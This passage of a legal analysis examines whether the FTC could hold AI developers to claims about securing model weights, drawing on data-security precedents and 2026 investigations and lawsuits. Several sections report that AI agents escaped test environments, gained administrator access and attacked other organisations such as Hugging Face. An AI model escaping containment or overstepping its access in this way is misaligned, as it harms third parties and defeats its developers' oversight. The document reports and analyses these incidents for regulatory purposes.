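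In its first three Privacy Shield cases, in September 2017, the FTC alleged that Decusoft, Tru Communication and Md7 had claimed to take part in the program without completing certification. It did not have to show that any of them had leaked or misused European data. All three sold mainly to other businesses. Decusoft, for instance, made human resources software, and Md7 managed property leases for wireless companies.

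The FTC later pursued RagingWire, a data-centre operator that let its certification lapse in 2018 but still claimed on its website for months that it was certified. RagingWire also sold its services to businesses. These cases suggest that the FTC can enforce a claim about a voluntary standard even if the claim appears in a policy document and the customers are companies with their own lawyers.

The FTC has also treated a company's claim to follow an industry's own code as a representation to consumers, as in its 2012 case against Google. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, small files that let a company track people across websites. According to the FTC, Google placed the cookies anyway. The complaint also accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's code of conduct, which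 required members to disclose how they collected and used data. Google paid a $22.5 million penalty without admitting liability.

The FTC could seek that penalty because an order from an earlier case, over Google's social network Buzz, already prohibited the company from misrepresenting its participation in privacy or security programmes. An AI developer without such an order would face no fine for the same conduct. But in its complaint, the FTC treated adherence to an industry code as something a company represents to its users. By analogy, a developer that falsely told customers it met RAND's SL3 could face a deception charge, even though RAND never meant its levels to be a compliance regime.

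A supplier's Privacy Shield certification was commercially valuable because it gave European companies the legal basis they needed to send personal data to the United States. No law requires companies to buy chatbots from developers with well-protected weights, so the FTC would have to show that an SL3 claim is commercially valuable for some other reason.

### The best case against

A developer's lawyer could concede that the framework is public, that the developer is a business and that some of its customers may have read the document, and still have a strong defence. The lawyer could argue that the developer wrote the framework to explain to policymakers how it intends to manage risks to society. The people most at risk from stolen weights are potential victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and most of them have no reason to consult the framework before they buy anything. On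 this view, a consumer protection agency that enforced the framework would be using a sales law to regulate national security.

The defence is persuasive for documents that developers never use in sales. It has become somewhat stronger since California began requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, because a company can now say that it published the document to obey the law. California separately bans false statements by frontier developers, whether or not anyone bought a product.

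The defence is much weaker if the developer repeats its claims to customers. If a salesperson tells a bank that the company's weights are secure against criminal gangs and attaches the framework as proof, the claim becomes part of a sale, whatever the framework's original purpose. The FTC's strongest case would therefore involve a specific statement about existing protection, made or repeated to business customers who asked about it, while a bare pledge in a policy document would probably not be enough.

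### The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. One was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Almost any amount of spending would satisfy that wording. The detailed text was firmer. It called for the companies to limit access to weights to people whose jobs required it, set up a robust programme for detecting insider threats and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

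The access limit is specific enough for the FTC to test. Investigators could check the list of people with access to a model's weights against their job descriptions. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those available at the time, but later frontier models easily meet that condition. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues took effect, so a developer might dispute whether they still apply.

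The bigger problem is that the companies made the commitments to the president, and the public learned of them mostly from the news. OpenAI also published them on its own website, which makes them more like the statements in the FTC's privacy cases. Even so, probably few customers subscribed to ChatGPT because of them.

Outsiders have also had trouble telling whether companies kept the promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score for weight security was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it, which would not violate Section 5.

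The accord of September 29, 2026 is a weaker basis for a case about model weights. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) described it as self-regulatory. Its reported terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls might extend to weights, but the reported terms do not commit the companies to any particular level of protection for them.

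The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue to enforce it as a contract. That alone would not prevent a deception case, since Privacy Shield was also voluntary. But companies joined Privacy Shield knowing that the FTC would police their claims. Signing an accord at the White House is also very different from selling a product. The FTC would have a better case if a signatory later told customers that it complied with the accord without having hired the auditor.

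### The FTC investigation of 2026

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, one day after the signing, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer to examine the technology's potential risk to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse such incidents.

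On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told her that the inquiry focused on potential violations of consumer protection law. The FTC was to send more demands to outside AI organisations.

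The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception claim. It could compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with the incident records. The marketing materials could also show whether salespeople ever used the security of model weights as a selling point.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in an expanding AI safety probe*). According to Infobae, an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing the same day. It warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

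The FTC had announced no formal action against either company by November 4. It is unclear whether the investigation covers weight security. The FTC has not said publicly that it does, and none of the reported descriptions of its demands mentions model weights. The phrase "security incidents" is broad enough to include an attempted theft, but the incidents that prompted the inquiry involved AI agents escaping from the developers' systems, whereas weight theft usually involves an outside intruder.

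### The state lawsuits

On the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. They mainly allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. The states also cited reported cybersecurity incidents as evidence of how the company manages risk, according to Mint (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for young users and would keep improving them.

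States can seek penalties that the FTC usually can't get in a first case. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing of advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). Florida had sought penalties of up to the same amount in a suit it filed on June 1 (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Texas followed in October with a suit under its deceptive trade practices law (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). These cases mostly concern what the chatbot tells its users, so they offer little guidance on model weights.

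In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, California filed the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments.

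California alleges that those assurances were misleading to both "OpenAI's customers and the public" and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The alleged misstatements concern how OpenAI conducts its research rather than a feature that customers use. This makes them similar to claims about weight security, since a customer typing a question into ChatGPT has no direct contact with either the test environment or the stored weights.

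The central allegations in the complaint's introduction are about containing AI agents. The introduction does not mention the theft of weights, but it does allege that agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

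California is suing partly under its unfair competition law, which Kasky also used against Nike. That gives the state a favourable precedent on commercial speech that the FTC would not automatically have in federal court. The state law also has its own tests for deception, so a win for California would not bind a judge applying Section 5. It would still give the FTC a court decision, which it now lacks, that an AI developer's public assurances about its internal security can mislead the people who buy its products.

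## What would show a claim of resistance to state attackers to be false

Even if a court accepted that a developer had made a security claim to its customers, the FTC would still have to show that the claim was misleading. Investigators could disprove Zoom's claim about its encryption keys by finding out how long the keys were, but they can't directly test a claim that foreign spies would fail to steal a model's weights, because they can't have a foreign intelligence agency attempt the theft. But the FTC can also ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

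### Substantiation

A company that makes an objective claim about its product also implies that it has good grounds for the claim. The FTC established this rule in 1972 in a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. It reasoned that buyers should not have to take an "economic gamble" on whether a product works, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021). *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an article on the decision, explains that a company can break the rule even if its claim is true. For example, a locksmith who advertises a "drill-proof" lock without ever drilling one has violated Section 5 even if the lock would have held.

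The FTC restated the rule in a 1984 policy statement. Companies must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it, and how much evidence that takes depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim;
- the product;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of gathering the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think is reasonable.

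A company that mentions evidence in an advertisement must have at least that much evidence, so a seller who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. For health and safety claims, and for many claims about how well a product works, the FTC has asked for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to Arnold & Porter (2011).

A developer has to have evidence for a security claim before making it. One that first tested its defences after receiving a letter from the FTC would already have broken the law, however well the defences performed. The FTC may still consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was as weak as it looked, and how broad an order should be. It normally asks for evidence privately, by letter or civil investigative demand, so a developer can hand over its test results without showing them to potential attackers.

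### Few security cases have tested the doctrine

The FTC has told security companies that they too need proof for their product claims. *So You Want To Market Your Security Product* (McSweeny and Alva, 2017), a presentation for the security industry, lists "guards against 100% of known ransomware variants" as a claim that needs proof. That proof must come from reliable testing of a kind "generally accepted in the industry".

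In its data-security cases, however, the FTC has mostly argued that a claim was false. Chris Hoofnagle's *Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy* says that by 2010 the agency was reading even bland statements about security as assurances of reasonable practices. It could then point to the company's poor practices and had little need to ask what tests the company had run. Szoka (2014) observed that the FTC had applied its deception power in settings very different from the advertising cases where it developed its approach to substantiation.

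The closest precedent is the FTC's case against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software for home security systems and claimed that its anti-spoofing technology could not be tricked by a photo or video. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company did not have adequate evidence for that claim. The agency did not have to show that a burglar had ever used a photo to get in. The order requires IntelliVision to have "competent and reliable testing" behind such claims, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Face Value*. IntelliVision settled, so no court decided how much testing a claim to resist attackers requires.

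### Three claims about model weights

A developer might make any of these claims to a business customer:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it | Would one theft prove it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our weights are encrypted at rest" | Storage settings and key records for every copy | One unencrypted stored copy | No |
| "We meet our published security standard" | Proof that each required safeguard exists and works | A required safeguard that is missing or broken | Only if the standard promises that this kind of thief will fail |
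| "Our weights are protected against state attackers" | Realistic attack exercises and expert review | Proof that much weaker attackers could succeed | Only if the claim means that no state could ever succeed |

Encryption at rest means that the copies on disk are scrambled. An engineer with access to the storage systems can check this much as they could check the length of Zoom's keys, although a large developer may have many copies and backups to find. A theft wouldn't disprove the claim, because the developer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief could copy them at that point or steal the key. The claim can also be true but mislead a customer who takes "encrypted" to mean that a thief couldn't use the file, for example if the developer keeps the key in the same folder.

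A developer that lists its safeguards and says it has all of them gives the FTC far more to check than one that promises only a result. RAND's SL3 requires two independent layers of defence around the weights, which an inspector can count. Anthropic's aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" is much harder to inspect because it describes a result. Even a successful theft might not contradict it, since the thief could be one of the attackers outside "most".

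A claim of resistance to state attackers has no settled meaning. A developer might mean only the standard operations that SL4 should stop, but a bank reading "protected against state attackers" could reasonably think it also covered the top-priority operations that SL5 should stop. The developer would then be liable if that broader reading was false. It could avoid this by naming the kind of operation it means.

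"Protected" is also a matter of degree. Suppose a developer's defences stop 95 percent of state operations, and it faces twenty in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The developer could truthfully say that it stops nearly every state attack and still probably lose its weights within the year.

Investigators would learn more from how the thief got in than from the theft itself. If a government's hackers used a default password on a forgotten server, almost anyone could have done the same, and the developer's claim to resist state attackers was false no matter who the thief was. If they spent four years placing an agent on the staff, the theft would show that the developer could not stop one of the hardest operations that states run, but its protection against other state operations could still be fairly strong.

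### Whether a lack of tests is enough

Under the substantiation doctrine, the FTC would not have to prove that a state could steal the weights. It would ask the developer for the evidence it relied on when it made the claim. The FTC would have a good case if the developer had only a SOC 2 audit, or only an exercise in which ten hired hackers attacked the company for three months. An attack of roughly that scale is what SL3 should stop, so the exercise is little evidence that the company could resist a state operation with ten times as many people.

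Most of the Pfizer factors favour the FTC here. A false claim could have very serious consequences. RAND put the budget of an SL4 attack at up to $10 million, about a twentieth of the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. A developer that can pay for that training can probably pay for a serious imitation of the attack, which weakens cost as an excuse for not testing. It may not be able to pay for an imitation of an SL5 operation, which has a budget of up to $1 billion, but it can choose not to claim that it could withstand one.

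The last factor, what experts think is reasonable, is the hardest to apply because the specialists RAND interviewed disagreed sharply. A developer could hire a respected expert who thinks the SL3 measures are enough, then cite that expert's favourable report on its design as a reasonable basis for its claim. The FTC would presumably call an expert who thinks no measures would be enough. Neither expert could point to a test that their profession accepts as decisive, because an exercise can't reproduce everything a state can do, such as threatening an engineer's family abroad.

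The FTC has fought over disputed evidence before. In 2013 it charged ECM Biofilms, which sold an additive that supposedly made plastic biodegrade, with having no reasonable basis for its claims. Skadden (2017) described how, in cases like this one, a majority of commissioners put the burden of substantiation on the company, over dissenters' objections. Who bears that burden would matter a great deal for claims about the security of model weights. Expert disagreement hurts a developer that must show its evidence was adequate, but it could defeat the FTC's case if the agency must show that the evidence was inadequate.

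A strict rule against claims that nobody knows how to test would forbid any statement about state attackers, including a carefully qualified one from a developer that had done everything experts could suggest. The rule has some force, since the developer chose the words. A substantiation challenge is strongest against a developer with no relevant evidence, or with evidence only about much weaker attackers. If the developer had paid for a serious review and described the result accurately, the FTC would be asking a judge to settle an argument that security experts have not settled.

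A reasonable basis for a claim can also go out of date. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that "traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient" (Hale, 2026). In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman said the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. A developer that believes this would struggle to defend a new claim with a test from before attackers had models this capable, even if the test was good at the time.

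### The reports about OpenAI's security

It can be hard to show from reports of poor security that a company's claim was false, as in a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026. Five unnamed people said that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with company leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some staff had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

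Two of the complaints, both from people Reuters did not name, were specific. One was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so an employee with access to the code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The other, made by three of the sources, was that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. No court or agency has made findings on either complaint.

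Better evidence comes from a break-in that OpenAI did not dispute. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts and, from there, into some internal systems, including the code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Three researchers have far fewer resources than a state agency. But OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights, and if that is right, the break-in doesn't show that Hacktron could have taken any.

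The hidden recorder attracted more attention, but so far it is weaker evidence about the security of model weights. OpenAI found the device on September 30 during a sweep of an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on October 9. Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. They charged him with intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty.

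Before a judge granted bail in November to the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters, prosecutors reported 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. They also told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now". The engineer's trial is due to begin on January 20, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Even a conviction would show only that an insider had recorded conversations, not whether he could have copied a model.

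Some of OpenAI's replies would be easier for the FTC to test than others. Investigators could search the code repository for weights. OpenAI says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, so investigators could request the dated reports and compare them with a list of those tools. Its statement that much of its most sensitive work is protected by "strict access controls" is vaguer, but an access list would show whether 20 people or 2,000 have access.

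After the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, the company said it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). This is a claim about what OpenAI knew in mid-October. Evidence of a theft found later would not make it false, but the claim would be misleading if OpenAI had hardly looked for any. The FTC could ask which logs the company had checked before it made the statement.

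OpenAI also said that its security programme was built to guard against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Read literally, this describes the programme's purpose, and a planning document that mentioned foreign governments might be enough to support it. But a customer could reasonably take it to mean that the programme can stop these attackers, and the FTC could then ask for the tests that support that claim. The FTC would also have to address the fact that OpenAI made the statement while answering questions about an arrest rather than selling a subscription.

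The staff warnings could be the most important evidence. The 1984 policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim and to rely on it. If executives received a memo saying that a foreign government could steal the weights and then approved a claim that it couldn't, they would have trouble showing that they had relied on any basis for it. But the FTC would need a warning about the weights from around the time of the claim. The published accounts are mostly about code and research documents, and some of the warnings are several years old.

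On November 2, OpenAI announced that researchers from the start-up Cathedral would join its staff in using its models to test its defences. A few days earlier, Cathedral had said that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached internal discussions of sensitive model details. The exercise could give OpenAI evidence, but only for claims it makes afterwards and only about attackers about as capable as Cathedral.

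### The risk that developers say less

If a precise claim can bring a lawsuit and a vague one can't, a company's lawyers will prefer the vague one. Customers and researchers would then know less about how developers protect their models, and careful developers would find it harder to distinguish themselves from careless ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* makes this argument about food advertising. Cereal advertisements about health benefits started a competition that taught the public about nutrition, and the claims would have done little harm if wrong. It argues that regulators should weigh harms and benefits case by case to avoid suppressing useful information.

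Claims about cereal are a poor guide to claims about model weights, because a false claim about weights could do far more damage. The worry about silence is still serious. Most of the companies that researchers graded on their White House commitments had already disclosed nothing about weight security. OpenAI also kept quiet about a 2023 breach, in which a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff and the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Stricter liability for claims would not discourage that kind of silence.

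Vague language still carries some risk, as Nomad found with its "security-first" slogan. Saying nothing would avoid that risk, but California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a bank that wants to know about security before signing a contract will expect an answer.

Developers can also limit a claim without making it meaningless. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a web page about its use of AI to find and fix its own security flaws, charts the urgent and high-severity findings that staff marked as complete. OpenAI notes beside the chart that this marking does not show that anyone independently verified the fixes. The chart is still informative, and the FTC would find it hard to argue that OpenAI had claimed more than it knew.

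Liability would probably push developers away from broad claims about state attackers and towards statements about encryption, access lists and particular tests. Customers care most about whether the defences would hold, which a bare assurance doesn't tell them. A developer that wrote "a team of 40 tried for six months and did not reach the weights" would tell them more, and the FTC could check the claim.

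## When weak security is unfair without any broken promise

In 2005 the FTC for the first time charged a company with unfair security without alleging a broken promise. Three other companies later challenged this use of the unfairness test in court.

### The statutory test

Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Congress added these three conditions to the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). It took them from a letter that the FTC sent to two senators in December 1980, when the agency was in political trouble. In 1978 the FTC had tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018).

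In the 1980 letter, the FTC said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". Most substantial injuries involve money. Health and safety risks can also count, but emotional harm ordinarily does not. The FTC added in a footnote that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or raises a significant risk of concrete harm. Card theft easily fits this standard, because hundreds of thousands of people may each lose a little money or spend hours dealing with their bank. A leaked medical record fits less easily, since the patient may suffer only embarrassment.

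The FTC normally expects customers to protect themselves by shopping around. A hotel guest could in theory hire an expert to inspect the hotel's network before booking, but the letter acknowledged that such precautions may cost too much for individuals. The agency must also weigh the drawbacks of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

Before 1980 the FTC had also claimed the power to condemn a practice because it offended public policy. It gave up public policy as an independent ground in a further letter in 1982, according to *Striking the Proper Balance* (2021), a paper on consumer redress. The 1994 amendment lets the FTC consider established public policies as evidence but says they "may not serve as a primary basis" for its decision. The FTC therefore couldn't call a company's security unfair simply because it undermined a national policy against foreign espionage.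 It would have to prove injury to consumers and could cite the policy only as supporting evidence.

### BJ's Wholesale: the first case without a promise

BJ's Wholesale Club had about 150 warehouse stores in the eastern United States and 8 million members. Its stores tracked stock with wireless scanners, which connected to the same in-store networks that handled customers' card details. In the FTC's *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005), the agency alleged five failings between November 2003 and February 2004:

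- BJ's did not encrypt the card data.
- It kept the data in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default user name and password.
- It did not use readily available measures to limit wireless access to its networks.
- It did too little to detect intruders or investigate security problems.
- It stored card data for up to 30 days without a business need, in violation of bank rules.

Thieves used counterfeit cards carrying the same data to buy several million dollars' worth of goods. Banks cancelled and reissued thousands of cards, and in the meantime customers couldn't use them to get credit or reach their bank accounts. The FTC did not say how the thieves had obtained the data. It alleged that a hacker "could have" got in through the wireless access points, and that customers had used the cards at BJ's before the fraud. BJ's settled, so the FTC never had to prove that the store's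 weak security led to the fraud.

The FTC's earlier security cases, including Microsoft, had relied on false statements to customers. BJ's was the first to rely only on missing safeguards, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case*. The commissioners unanimously approved a settlement that required BJ's to set up a security programme and have an outside professional audit it every other year for 20 years. The company faced a more immediate cost from banks and credit unions, whose outstanding claims totalled about $13 million in May 2005, according to the FTC's announcement of the settlement.

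On the day of that announcement, FTC Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras gave the Senate Commerce Committee a broad reading of Section 5. According to Arnold & Porter's *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony* (2005), she said it required all companies holding sensitive data to have procedures to secure it if failing to do so was likely to cause substantial harm.

Some lawyers found the case troubling. In *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, Goldman (2005) wrote that he couldn't tell how BJ's practices differed from industry standards. If they didn't, every restaurant and gas station that took credit cards was at risk. The objection is fair if other shops also left card data unencrypted, but it is weaker against the storage charge, because BJ's had allegedly broken the banks' own rules.

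### Wyndham's three break-ins

Wyndham, a hotel company, licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel stored guests' names, addresses and card details on a system connected to the others through a network run from Wyndham's data centre. A weakness at one hotel could therefore expose guests at many others.

Hackers broke in three times in less than two years. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) sets out the FTC's account:

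| Date | How the hackers got in | What they took |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | They entered one Phoenix hotel's network, then guessed user names and passwords until they reached an administrator account | Data on more than 500,000 accounts, which they sent to a web domain in Russia |
| March 2009 | They used an administrator account | Card data of about 50,000 customers, from 39 hotels |
| Late 2009 | They used an administrator account again | Card data of about 69,000 customers, from 28 hotels |

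Wyndham allegedly missed the second intrusion for two months, until customers complained about fraudulent charges. It then found that the systems of more than 30 hotels contained malware used in the first attack. It learned of the third intrusion in January 2010 from a credit card company that had received complaints. The FTC said the three intrusions exposed the card details of more than 619,000 customers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Customers allegedly were never reimbursed for some of the charges and spent time sorting out the rest.

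The FTC alleged that Wyndham's security had basic failings. Hotels stored card numbers in readable text. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that developed the system. Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points between the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet. It let at least one hotel connect with an operating system that hadn't had a security update in more than three years. It also lacked an adequate inventory of the computers on its network, so it couldn't trace the source of at least one attack.

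The FTC sued Wyndham in June 2012, alleging both unfairness and deception. The deception charge concerned a privacy policy in which Wyndham said it used "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls. Wyndham asked the district court to dismiss both charges and lost. It then appealed on the unfairness charge before any trial, so the appeals court had to treat the FTC's allegations as true.

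### The Third Circuit's answers

In August 2015, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the FTC on the two questions it had agreed to decide. It held that the agency's unfairness power covered cybersecurity and that Wyndham had fair notice that its practices could break the law.

Wyndham argued that conduct is unfair only if it is unscrupulous or unethical, but the court found no such requirement in the precedents. Wyndham also argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. The court replied that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm caused by criminals, and it thought Wyndham would have had particular trouble arguing that the second and third attacks were unforeseeable.

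Wyndham warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for being sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The judges called this alarmist and replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune from suit if it left so many peels on the floor that 619,000 customers fell.

Wyndham's better argument was that if the FTC already had general authority over data security, Congress would have had no reason to pass later laws telling it to write data-protection rules for financial institutions and children's websites, among others. The court found that Congress did have good reasons. The later laws required the FTC to write rules, whereas Section 5 only allowed it to act, and some of them gave it an easier procedure or a lighter burden of proof.

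Wyndham said fair notice entitled it to "ascertainable certainty" about which security measures the FTC required. Courts have used that standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. But Wyndham had argued seven times that no FTC interpretation of the law on cybersecurity deserved deference. The judges accepted that position and concluded that, if the court was to interpret the statute itself, Wyndham needed notice only of what the statute meant. A law regulating business fails that less demanding test only if it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all.

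The Third Circuit thought the unfairness test was clear enough because it is a cost-benefit analysis. A court would compare the likelihood and size of the harm to consumers at a given level of security with what stronger security would cost consumers. Suppose better firewalls would have added $500,000 to guests' bills and cut the chance of a $10.6 million fraud by 20 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.20 × $10.6 million, or $2.12 million, which is more than the $500,000 cost, so going without the firewalls would fail the test.

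The court admitted that some cases would be close but did not think this was one of them. The FTC had alleged that Wyndham used no firewall at critical points, which is much worse than using a weak one. In a 2007 guide for businesses, the agency had advised against many of the practices it later alleged. Its 2006 complaint against the card processor CardSystems Solutions also contained five allegations that closely matched those against Wyndham. The judges agreed with Wyndham that past consent orders offered little guidance, since they contain no admission of liability and deal with future conduct.

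The court left the question of whether Wyndham's security had been unfair for later stages of the case, which never took place. The FTC had argued that guests couldn't avoid the injury partly because Wyndham's privacy policy had misled them, and the court found this plausible. It did not decide whether guests could reasonably have avoided the harm if there had been no such policy. The best-known ruling on unfair security therefore relied in part on a company's false assurances.

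Wyndham settled in December 2015 without paying a fine. For 20 years it must run a security programme for payment card data and have it audited annually against the card industry's standard. The auditor must also certify that Wyndham treats its franchised hotels' networks as untrusted, so that a hacker who gets into one hotel can't easily move to the rest. If thieves take more than 10,000 card numbers, Wyndham must have the breach assessed and send the FTC the results.

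### LabMD and the exposed patient file

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program used mostly for music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had set it to share everything in her documents folder. From July 2007 to May 2008, the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. Between two and five million people were logged in to the file-sharing network at any given time.

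A security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file in February 2008. It later offered to sell LabMD help with the problem. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

In August 2013, the FTC issued a complaint alleging that LabMD's whole security programme was unreasonable, though it could have charged the laboratory only with letting staff install unauthorised software. An administrative law judge heard the case first and dismissed it, concluding that the FTC had not proved that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to.

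The full Commission reversed that decision in July 2016. It found that LabMD had not adequately trained its staff, assessed its risks or monitored how employees used its network. It also found that the disclosure of the file was itself a substantial injury, because it caused an intangible privacy harm, and that the file's exposure on LimeWire had been likely to cause substantial injury.

The second ground fits the 1980 letter, which covered significant risks of concrete harm. Identity thieves can use Social Security numbers, and millions of strangers could have downloaded these. The first ground fits the letter less well because the letter said that subjective harms would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It is still defensible, since patients expect a laboratory to keep their test results confidential and cannot check whether it does.

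The Commission ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, have it assessed every two years for 20 years, and notify the people affected. LabMD had already gone out of business, but it appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, suspended the order while it considered the case.

### What the Eleventh Circuit decided and what it assumed

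In June 2018 the court threw out the order because it was too vague to enforce. The order required LabMD to rebuild its security to a standard of reasonableness that, in the judges' view, nobody could determine, and it did not prohibit any specific practice.

The Eleventh Circuit explained the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD has failed to adopt some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and the FTC's expert says it does. The judge can't determine from the order which of them is right. If the judge requires *x* anyway, the FTC can come back later for *y* and then *z*, until the court is in effect managing the company. At the time, a company that violated such an order could owe up to $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing one, so the court thought the order's requirements had to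 be clear.

A narrower order might have survived. The judges suggested that the FTC could have told LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. The FTC has since written more specific duties into its orders, including the one against Zoom.

The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had negligently failed to maintain reasonable security, that this had invaded patients' privacy, and that the failure was therefore an unfair practice. That assumption doesn't set a precedent for either side. The court decided the case on the vagueness of the order, an issue that took up only six pages of the two sides' combined briefs, according to Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018).

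The most important disputes in the case therefore remained open. The administrative law judge and the Commission had disagreed about whether exposing a file is a substantial injury when nobody has shown that anyone misused it, and the appeals court didn't say who was right. LabMD had also argued that unfairness requires conduct that is "deceptive or reckless", not just negligent, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Eleventh Circuit Avoids Opining on the FTC's Authority*, but the court didn't rule on that either.

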